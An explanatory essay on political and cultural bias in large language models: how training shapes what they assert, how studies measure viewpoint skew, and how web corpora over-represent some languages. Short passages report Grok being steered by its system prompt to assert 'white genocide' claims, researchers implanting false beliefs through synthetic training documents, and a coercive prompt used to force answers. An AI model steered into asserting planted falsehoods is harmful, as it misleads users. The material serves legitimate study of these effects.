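# Bias in what large language models treat as true: training data, viewpoint skew and effects on belief

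## What it means for a model to treat something as true

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them questions they once answered with an encyclopedia or a search engine. Developers train the models on enormous collections of writing, and some people, languages and institutions account for far more of that writing than others. Critics fear that the models will present the views of those who wrote the most to everyone else as plain fact. A common reply is that when most texts agree on a claim, it is usually because the claim is true.

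Deciding between these positions requires knowing something about how a model produces an answer and thinking carefully about what it could mean for a program to treat a claim as true.

### From corpus to answer

A language model learns from a body of text called a corpus. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives stretches of this text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, describes a flagship model pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, with a large share from the web. About ten trillion tokens of the pretraining data were synthetic, meaning machine-written.

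Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in the style of its training data. Given a question, it may produce an answer or just more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example answers and judgements of answers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 as a combination of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and direct preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example answers. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, and developers keep those scored highest by a second model trained to imitate human preferences. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to make the one people preferred more probable and the other less probable.

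A trained model receives a user's question along with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci’s Nightmare*, a lecture on AI and culture, notes that a request for a cake recipe may arrive with hundreds of other instructions. These can change what a chatbot asserts. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, began to connect unrelated questions to "white genocide" in South Africa, and told users that it had instructions to accept this as real. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents, often by web search, for the model to read before it answers.

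The model uses all this text to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the example of an answer about machine learning and epistemology that has reached "process of knowledge". The model continues with "acquisition", then a comma, then "justification". Many current models use the same procedure to write out reasoning before they answer.

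### Why prediction contains no check against the world

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as matching a distribution. If *p* is the distribution of text in the corpus and *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a passage *x*, training minimises the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over passages drawn from *p*. This average, the loss, is lowest when *p̂* equals *p*, and its formula has no term for whether a passage is accurate.

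*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a corpus that repeats endlessly that the capital of France is Berlin. To use invented numbers, suppose that of every hundred passages naming the capital, ninety say Berlin and ten say Paris. A model that gives Berlin a probability of 0.9 and Paris 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33. One that gives Paris 0.99 and Berlin 0.01 has an average loss of about 4.1, so training would push it back towards Berlin.

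Truth can still affect training indirectly, because true statements are consistent with one another in ways that help prediction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes a toy corpus in which each passage makes two statements. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both name an attribute at random from a set of size *A*. A model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of passage can at best give the true second attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*A*. If ρ is 0.8 and *A* is 10, that probability is 0.82 and the average loss is about 0.87. Knowing the kind of passage would cut the loss to about 0.46, and the first statement provides most of that information. Training therefore favors a model that distinguishes reliable passages from unreliable ones, but not one that prefers the reliable ones, since the lowest loss in an unreliable passage comes from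 reproducing its unreliability.

Real corpora contain many errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that base models may replicate them, though post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also show that an error-free corpus would not prevent falsehoods. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because nothing else in the text would let it work them out. Models seldom err on facts that the corpus repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday. Facts between these two extremes matter more for bias. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that an imbalance in the corpus can make a false continuation more probable than the correct one, particularly where the correct fact is rare or writers express it inconsistently. This is most likely to affect people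 and places that little has been written about.

### A behavioural definition

A language model has no separate store of checked facts to inspect, so researchers have to judge what it treats as true by its behaviour. A model treats a claim as true if it asserts the claim consistently when the question is reworded and relies on it when answering other questions.

Treating a claim as true is evidently a matter of degree, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *Believe It or Not* why a single answer is not enough to judge it. They implanted false facts in a Llama model one at a time, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the correct figure is 350 °F). Then they set tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the false facts affected the model's work on these tasks, whether the researchers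 had used a persuasive system prompt or further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted. But when a second model argued against the claim for four turns, the prompted model often abandoned it, while the model with the extra training mostly kept it. In some cases the results were mixed. For example, a model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text.

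Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured such consistency in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models for 16 different judgements and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, a hidden-role game, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions also shifted when the researchers reframed the same choice as a bet. In two models examined more closely, about half the variation in stated probabilities for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write out first, so a model may express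 somewhat different beliefs to two users who ask the same question.

Whether any of this amounts to belief depends on what belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) contrasts two theories. On the first, having a belief consists in being disposed to think and act in certain ways, so a system built on a language model can have beliefs. On the second, belief requires the functional organisation that psychology finds in human minds, and such a system may not qualify because its internal workings differ so much from ours. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) are more sceptical, arguing in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a model trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Lopez-Sola and colleagues leave the question open, but mention the philosopher David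 Chalmers's term "quasi-beliefs" for states that explain some of the same things beliefs do. Researchers can study bias without settling the question, because users encounter the model's behaviour.

### Error, dispute, value and framing

An invented example helps to distinguish the ways an answer can be wrong, or can favor one side without being wrong. In May 1911, soldiers fired on striking dockworkers in the port of Sandrel. The official inquiry counted 31 dead, the dockers' union counted 140, and historians still disagree about the number.

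A chatbot that dates the shooting to 1921 makes a factual error that anyone with access to the archive can correct. The number of dead is a disputed fact, because there is a true figure but the evidence does not settle it. A chatbot that answers 31 without mentioning the union's count takes a side. Whether the governor was right to send troops is a value judgement that can't be settled by any document.

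Suppose the chatbot answers that the strike had closed the port for six weeks, that bread prices in the capital had doubled, that troops restored order on 4 May, that trade resumed within days, and that the number of casualties remains in dispute. Another answer begins with a wage cut, mentions that the governor held shares in the port company and names the dead. Every sentence in both answers is accurate, but they would leave readers with different ideas of what happened at Sandrel. The answers differ in framing, which is what an answer selects, emphasises and takes for granted, whether or not its statements are accurate.

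### Hegemony and the web

The phrase "restored order" in the first answer presupposes that the closed port was the disorder and that the shooting remedied it. Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist leader whom Mussolini's government imprisoned in 1926, developed a theory about this kind of language. As Zuckerman retells it, Gramsci wanted to know why revolution had succeeded in Russia while similar labour protests in Italy ended in fascism. He concluded that capitalism rested not only on ownership and force but also on schools, newspapers and the church, which taught people to see the existing order as common sense. He called this kind of dominance hegemony. A hegemonic framing therefore presents a dominant group's outlook as common sense or plain fact.

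Bender and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They argue that the range of people and views represented narrows at each step as text enters a training corpus. Access to the internet is uneven, so younger people and richer countries write more of the text. Drawing on particular sites narrows the range further. The corpus for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors have found that between 8.8 and 15 per cent are women and girls. Harassment drives some groups off the large platforms. The blogs and forums they set up elsewhere attract fewer links, so crawlers are less likely to find them, and filters that clean the collected text can remove still more. Bender and colleagues conclude that a large corpus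 is not necessarily a diverse one. They add that a model can lock in old values, because social movements change how people describe events and a fixed corpus keeps the earlier descriptions. Retrieval has since weakened that last point for news, but it is less clear that a few fetched pages displace a vocabulary learned from trillions of tokens.

Most of this evidence is about who writes. It does not securely establish which views dominate, because young men on Reddit do not share the views of those in power on every subject. Bender and colleagues also cite tests of models, such as one in which BERT, a Google model, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Those tests bear on stereotypes more than on contested questions of politics or history. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of the paper but objected that reflecting a corpus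 as it is is also a legitimate aim for a model, and that preferring otherwise is a political choice. His objection concerns how models should behave and does not dispute the paper's account of the corpus.

Zuckerman's lecture restates the argument in Gramsci's terms and adds a feedback loop. Models write text that goes onto the web, and later models learn from it, so reinforcement that once needed teachers and editors becomes automatic. He counts himself among the beneficiaries. His personal blog ranks 42,458th among all sources in C4, a widely used corpus of web pages, while Indonesian, with some 200 million speakers, has too little text online to contribute much to a model. A Kashmiri colleague of his finds that ChatGPT opens stories set in London or Paris well but fills a story set in Srinagar with generic details of the developing world. Zuckerman also argues that the values absorbed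 in training are very hard to remove. His proof is Grok, whose engineers, he says, have had to rely on the system prompt to try to make it agree with Musk. This part of his case is weaker because he assumes that they tried deeper methods and failed.

### When the majority is right

Zuckerman reports the finding that most challenges his own thesis. A study gave five models pairs of contradictory statements, such as that the Earth is 6,000 years old and that it is billions of years old. The models, including Grok, agreed on virtually all of them, and their consensus generally matched scientific opinion. This agreement could reflect hegemony, but the geological evidence explains it just as well. A view may be widely shared because it is correct, in which case a model that reproduces it is right for a good reason. Lopez-Paz, though sceptical of likelihood as a guide to truth, says of the sentence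 "Paris is the capital of France" that "it is probable because it is true".

He also explains how to tell when the defence works. A claim is trustworthy when independent sources, such as newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias, support it, but not when only the largest source makes it and all the others contradict it. How often a claim appears in a corpus is weak evidence that its sources are independent. The figure of 31 dead at Sandrel might appear in every schoolbook because they all copied the inquiry. The defence is therefore strong for the age of the Earth, where many dating methods converge, and weaker for facts that trace back to one interested party. It is weakest on values and framing. Most texts may describe order as having been restored, but that description isn't something their authors could all have measured correctly.

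### Three separate claims

Discussion of AI and hegemony often conflates three independent claims. One is that the models' answers are skewed. Skew is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. For example, an answer about the age of the Earth that matches the view of geologists may be far from the opinions of a devout population.

Skew in a model's answers need not come from its training data. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, distinguishes gaps in the data from generative models' tendency to overproduce the dominant patterns in that data. This tendency would make minority views rarer in the output even if the corpus were perfectly representative. Post-training can also shift answers by itself. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a Llama base model and its post-trained version a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe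 and alive. The base model scored within the human range on all three scales, and the post-trained version scored below it. To show that the corpus is responsible for a skew, researchers need to compare models that differ only in their training corpus.

The last claim is that people who rely on the models come to think more alike. Even a chatbot with no skew might have this effect if millions of people who used to consult different books now received the same paragraph. Users who ignored a skewed chatbot, or checked it against other sources, would not be affected in this way. Some of the convergence would be ordinary learning, as when people correct a mistaken date. On the value judgements and framings of a case like Sandrel, it would reduce variety without improving accuracy.

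## How viewpoint skew is measured and what recent tests find

To measure viewpoint skew, researchers get a model to express opinions, score them and compare the scores with a baseline. A choice at any of these steps can create an apparent skew or hide a real one. In June 2026, for example, The Washington Post found that OpenAI's model gave more one-sided political answers than any other it tested. Within weeks, researchers in Sweden found that OpenAI's model wrote balanced texts more often than five competitors. Both results may well be right, because the two teams measured different things.

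### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. A popular choice is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found twelve papers that used this test on language models. Ten of them used prompts that pressed the model to pick one of the four answers, a design known as forced choice.

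Researchers still use the format. In February and March 2026, a Danish team had several leading models take positions on statements from candidate tests, the online questionnaires that match voters with politicians (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026). The team mapped the statements on much the same two axes. In *AI Values Dashboard* (2026), Phan, Mazeika and colleagues instead make models choose between two people, companies or countries at a time and build a ranking from thousands of these choices.

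Fixed answers are easy to collect and compare across models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on these grounds, while conceding that it misses the nuance of open-ended answers. It also cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on many questionnaires. But a score of three points left of zero is hard to interpret, because the test's designers chose the zero point and it may not match the average opinion of any population.

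### Comparison with opinion surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used public opinion as the baseline in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, along with the answers given by the overall public and by 60 demographic groups. They recorded the probability each of nine models assigned to every option and compared these probabilities with the distribution of human answers.

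They use the Wasserstein distance, *W*, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move along the scale. The largest possible distance with *N* options is *N* − 1, so they score each question as 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1), where 1 is a perfect match, and average the scores.

Suppose a survey asks how much people worry about a new technology, and 40 per cent answer "a great deal", 30 per cent "a fair amount", 20 per cent "not much" and 10 per cent "not at all". A model answers "a fair amount" every time. For the public's answers to match the model's, the "a great deal" and "not much" answers (60 per cent in total) must move one step, and the "not at all" answers (10 per cent) must move two. The distance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, and the score is 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73.

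A model that always answers "a great deal", the public's most common answer, has a distance of 1.0 and a score of about 0.67. A model with the public's percentages in reverse order, so that 40 per cent of its answers are "not at all", has the same distance and score, even though it is much less worried than the public and the first model only repeats the most common answer. A low score can therefore mean that a model leans one way, that it lacks variety, or both.

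Santurkar and colleagues found that each of the 60 demographic groups they studied was closer to overall American opinion than any of the models was. The typical gap between a model and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, and its approval of Joe Biden exceeded 99 per cent. On a scale where higher scores mean closer agreement, it scored 0.72 against liberals and 0.66 against the very conservative, while the base model davinci scored 0.77 against both. The post-trained model was thus further from liberals than the base model was, even though liberals were the ideological group it matched best. The difference between its two scores shows its lean, but its low scores overall are due in large part to how little its answers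 vary. The lean also varied by topic, and on religion the same model was closest to conservatives.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model and found its answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. The model's answer was far from every country's, including those it matched best on average.

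They used a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would score zero for similarity, the same as a model that always answered "not at all". Under the Wasserstein measure, the "a fair amount" model would score 0.67 and the "not at all" model would score zero. The choice of measure can therefore change how models rank, even when their answers are identical.

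Durmus and colleagues also asked the model to answer as someone from a particular country. This brought its answers closer to that country's on average, but the model sometimes exaggerated the country's views. Answering as a Russian, it gave a 74 per cent probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31 per cent of Russians hold.

### Answers in the model's own words

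Both methods assume that the option a model picks matches the stance it would express elsewhere. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested this assumption on ten models, using the 62 propositions of the Political Compass.

The researchers first presented the four options without insisting that the model choose. Four of the ten models never picked one, and even the model that chose most often gave no choice on about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 of these failures, 95 per cent stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, and 63 per cent gave arguments for both sides. The researchers then applied increasing pressure, up to a prompt claiming that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die unless the model chose. Under pressure, GPT-3.5 mostly chose an option, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. A forced answer from a model that would otherwise give both sides is weak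 evidence of a stance.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. When forced to choose an answer, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis when asked how it "perceives" each proposition and −3.2 when asked to "state" its opinion. Across ten such paraphrases, its position on the compass varied by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options and had two models write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition, still telling them to take a clear side. GPT-3.5 changed from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither changed in the other direction. This suggests a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements, or of disagreeing in essays, more than a change of political outlook. The changes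 still altered the political result, because about two thirds of those on economic questions were towards the right.

These findings weaken claims about a model's exact position more than claims about the direction of its lean. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten paraphrases, which gives some support to researchers who defend questionnaires. The tests date from January 2024, and Smolin and Wilder's later finding that more capable models are more consistent across questions suggests that the instability has probably lessened. The main recommendation, which has held up better, is to test models on tasks that people actually give them, vary the wording, and limit the conclusion to the setting of the test.

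Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) put this into practice in *IssueBench*. From 1.77 million opening messages that users had sent to chatbots, they extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for requesting a piece of writing, such as a blog post, an essay or "a very bad and chaotic rap". They combined every template with neutral, positive and negative wordings of every issue, which gave 2.49 million prompts, and used 636,000 of these to test eight models. One of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, also labelled every text, including its own, on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

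The models still took stances when issues were worded neutrally. On at least 70 per cent of the issues, at least half of each model's texts had the same label. For GPT-4o-mini, this was true of 180 of the 212 issues, and the most common label was for or against on 111 of them. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence. The model was almost always balanced on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently supported gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, which divide American voters.

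The researchers could compare the models with Democratic and Republican voters on 20 issues, using polls of volunteers on the website iSideWith. They subtracted the share opposed from the share in favour to get a score from −1 to 1. The average gap was about 0.3 between models and Democrats and about 0.8 between models and Republicans. On half the issues the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. This last result needs caution because the voters' score measures how far people agree with one another, while the model's score measures how consistently it takes a side. For example, Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty and so score −0.04, while a model that wrote mildly critical essays about it every time would score −1.

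In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood responded to the same objection by giving Claude Sonnet each of 55 World Values Survey items twice, once as a survey question and once as a request for advice.

### Who judges the slant

Open-ended answers avoid the problem of forced choice, but someone has to read and score hundreds of thousands of texts. Researchers usually use a language model for this. In *IssueBench*, the labelling model almost never confused support with opposition, though it often confused texts that took one side throughout with texts that mostly did. Judging political slant is harder than identifying which side a text takes. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They recognised 19 per cent of far-left articles but only 2 per cent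 of far-right ones. Developers' own tests have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two grading models and finds that they seem to weigh the parts of even-handedness differently.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked users to judge slant. They asked 24 models about 30 political topics, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. They then showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who gave 180,126 assessments of slant. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and they saw one widely used model that way on 24 of the 30 topics. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 questions.

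Respondents' politics affected their ratings, and Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence, since people rarely notice a slant towards their own side. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, published by Free Systems, describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025 and breaks down the ratings of five major models by party. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of them. Hall also writes that language models' ratings of slant often differed from the public's.

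Model rankings changed between rounds. In May 2025, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) listed Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. By late summer, Gemini was still the most neutral, but respondents now saw Grok as the most left-leaning, despite Elon Musk's campaign against "woke" AI.

This method measures perception, and a reader can see slant in an answer that is simply accurate. Westwood and colleagues reply that they chose questions of values, which facts can't settle, and that members of both parties and independents all saw slant. They also found that telling the models to be neutral made the answers more ambivalent and reduced the perceived slant. However, the ratings reflect what Americans considered even-handed in 2025, so they may not apply in other countries.

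### The Washington Post: thirty words

For the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (26 June 2026), Schaul took his questions from Westwood's study and told each model to answer in no more than 30 words. He marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave only left-leaning arguments nearly as often. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the other 7 per cent were exclusively left-leaning. Grok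 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were wholly left-leaning. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. He asked every question five times and used a language model to classify the repeats. Its classifications matched his own 98 per cent of the time, and the shares of left and right arguments stayed fairly stable across the repeats.

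Anthropic's objection that people don't usually limit Claude to such short answers is stronger. Thirty words leave little room for a second point of view, so the limit acts as a mild forced choice. It can't explain the whole result, since Gemini gave both sides under the same limit. The test shows which argument a model gives when it has room for little else, which is useful to know for products that give short answers. A longer answer might well include the other side. The coding also didn't measure emphasis, so an answer with one clause for the right and three for the left would count as both.

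### The Swedish election: 148,000 texts

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted *IssueBench* for the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy propositions from three voting guides (websites that match people's opinions with those of the parties) and added ten of their own. They combined these 107 issues with 77 writing tasks and three wordings, and gave the resulting Swedish prompts to six models. This produced 148,302 responses, almost all of them usable.

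They scored each text from +2, for exclusive support of the proposition, to −2, for exclusive opposition, and averaged the scores by issue. For example, 12 of Grok's neutrally prompted texts favoured introducing a third legal gender, 25 were balanced and 37 were opposed, for an average of −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also much more favourable to requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, averaging +1.22 compared with −0.03 for the others. OpenAI's model differed from the rest in that most of its texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 issues. The remaining four models had similar profiles.

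All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model remained closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin. When Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) publicised the study in October, Bruinsma said the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics.

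However, the scoring makes that outcome more likely. The voting guides give each party a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every issue, never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be 1 where the party's position was mild and 2 where it was strong. It would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever their direction. The study's average distances all lie between 1.45 and 1.92, within the range of 1 to 2 that a perfectly balanced model would produce.

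The models also tended to support whatever proposition they were given. No model wrote mainly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues under neutral wording. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the first is a progressive demand and the second a conservative one. The wording may be partly responsible. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already specifies a side. A model that argues for left-wing and right-wing proposals alike will be about equally far from every party, so it may look centrist when it is only complying with the prompt.

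The finding that Grok differs from the other five models is more reliable than the finding that those five sit in the centre, because all six received the same prompts. Even so, the scores depend on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled every text. The researchers have prepared a sample of 540 texts to check its labels against human judgement but have not finished the comparison.

### The Economist: a map of the world's values

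In July 2026 The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 models. The survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. Researchers use some of its questions to place countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival", which emphasizes economic security and safety, to "self-expression", which emphasizes personal freedom. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length, reports that most models' answers placed them in the secular, self-expressive quarter with the Western democracies, generally further from the center than those countries. Grok's answers also favored self-expression but were more traditional than those of nearly all countries.

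The models also differed widely from one another. Tunguz (2026), an investor who wrote about the results, points out that a Gemini model and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba were close together at the self-expression end. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had nearly the same position, while two DeepSeek models were far apart. You evidently can't infer much about a model's position from its country of origin. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) had already compared ten Chinese and ten American models on the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about morality, and concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models.

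The Economist used a regular poll of American voters as a second baseline. It gave the models questions from the poll and placed the answers on economic and social axes. In English, most models leaned left. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model. The Grok models were nearer the centre on economics but as liberal as the rest on social issues.

*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, by Han and Liu, found that answers to 260 of the survey's items clustered more by the language of the question than by model, so a map based on answers in English may not hold for answers in Chinese.

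### Why the results can all hold

Test results differ most for OpenAI's model. The Post asked what the United States should do and allowed 30 words for the answer. The Swedish prompts were for analyses, speeches and opinion pieces of up to about a thousand tokens, which leaves ample room to present a second side. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the model. Asking one version the same questions at both lengths would show how much of the difference comes from length.

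Judging the same answer by another country's politics can reverse its label. Support for single-payer health care puts a model on the left in the Post's test, but it would hardly distinguish one party from another in Sweden, where taxes already pay for most health care. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Democratic lean in *IssueBench* because Swedish politics is further left than American politics on taxation and welfare. Sweden is also near the secular, self-expressive corner of the World Values Survey's map, so a model that is moderate by Swedish standards can be extreme by the world's.

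The claim that most models lean left of the American public has the strongest support. The lean appears in questionnaires, in essays written for realistic requests, in ratings by Democrats as well as Republicans, and in The Economist's comparison with voters, and these methods have different weaknesses. The Post's test is only partly independent evidence because it reused Westwood's questions. The size of the lean is much less certain, since it varies with the length of the answer, the formula and the version of the model. All these tests used new conversations, whereas a regular user's chatbot may draw on earlier ones.

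Tests of Grok agree more on gender issues than on its overall leaning. It leaned left on average in the Post's test and was to the right of the other models in the Swedish test. But The Decoder notes that in the Post's test it took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, and in the Swedish test it argued against a third legal gender. When The Economist asked whether schools should teach that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Grok answered that they should teach "the truth, grounded in biology". ChatGPT generally agreed with the proposal, and Claude set out both sides. The Economist found Grok as liberal as its rivals on average across all social issues, but that average hides their difference on gender.

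## What goes into training text and how much of it is disclosed

The text that models learn from is one possible source of these leanings. Nobody outside the companies that develop them can read that text for most of the models people use. But a few large corpora are public, and researchers have used them to find out whose writing tends to be left out and whose gets repeated when developers turn the web into training data.

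Suppose there are two web pages about the Sandrel shooting. One, an entry in a national encyclopedia, gives the inquiry's figure of 31 dead. The other, published by the dockers' union, names 140 dead and includes family recollections, some in a regional language. Both pages are public, but the first is much more likely to end up in a model's training data.

### Collection and language

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies part of the web and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. The crawling software starts with a list of addresses and follows their links, so it tends to miss the rarely linked sites that concerned Bender and colleagues.

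Small sites still supply much of what Common Crawl collects. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ranked the domains in the crawl by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. In August 2026 the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times, supplied 2.7 per cent of pages with a reasonable amount of text. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor, supplied 70.5 per cent. Common Crawl notes that the biggest sites tend to be underrepresented because its crawler limits the load it puts on any one server. The raw crawl is therefore less dominated by powerful institutions than Bender and Zuckerman's arguments might suggest, although small business sites like the roofer's rarely discuss politics.

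The imbalance between languages is much clearer. According to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), English was the main language of 40.6 per cent of pages in the July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.3 per cent for Turkish and 0.7 per cent for Persian. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares slightly older page shares with each language's share of the world's speakers. The last column divides the page share by the speaker share.

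| Language | Crawled pages (%) | World's speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English ranks only third by this ratio because the ratio counts second-language speakers, who make up most of its speakers. It would be far ahead if only native speakers were counted. The Arabic figure may be too low, since *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, suggests that the language detector misses much Arabic text because of its dialects and script. *M-GATE* also reports that just 0.01 per cent of pages are in Tagalog, which it attributes to the Philippine internet being mostly in English. A large share of English text therefore does not necessarily mean a large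 share of American or British opinion.

Other ways of counting give very different results. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English on 49.5 per cent of websites. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) puts it at only 22 per cent of pages on the million most visited sites, because it accounts for sites that publish in several languages. A model learns from the version of a page that the crawler fetched. In one crawl described in Common Crawl's release notes, the software requested English content, so a site with several versions would probably have sent its English one. Common Crawl says that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and has asked volunteers for help. According to one of its progress reports, 67 contributors had added over 4,700 addresses in other languages to the list from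 which its crawler starts, which is very few compared with two billion pages.

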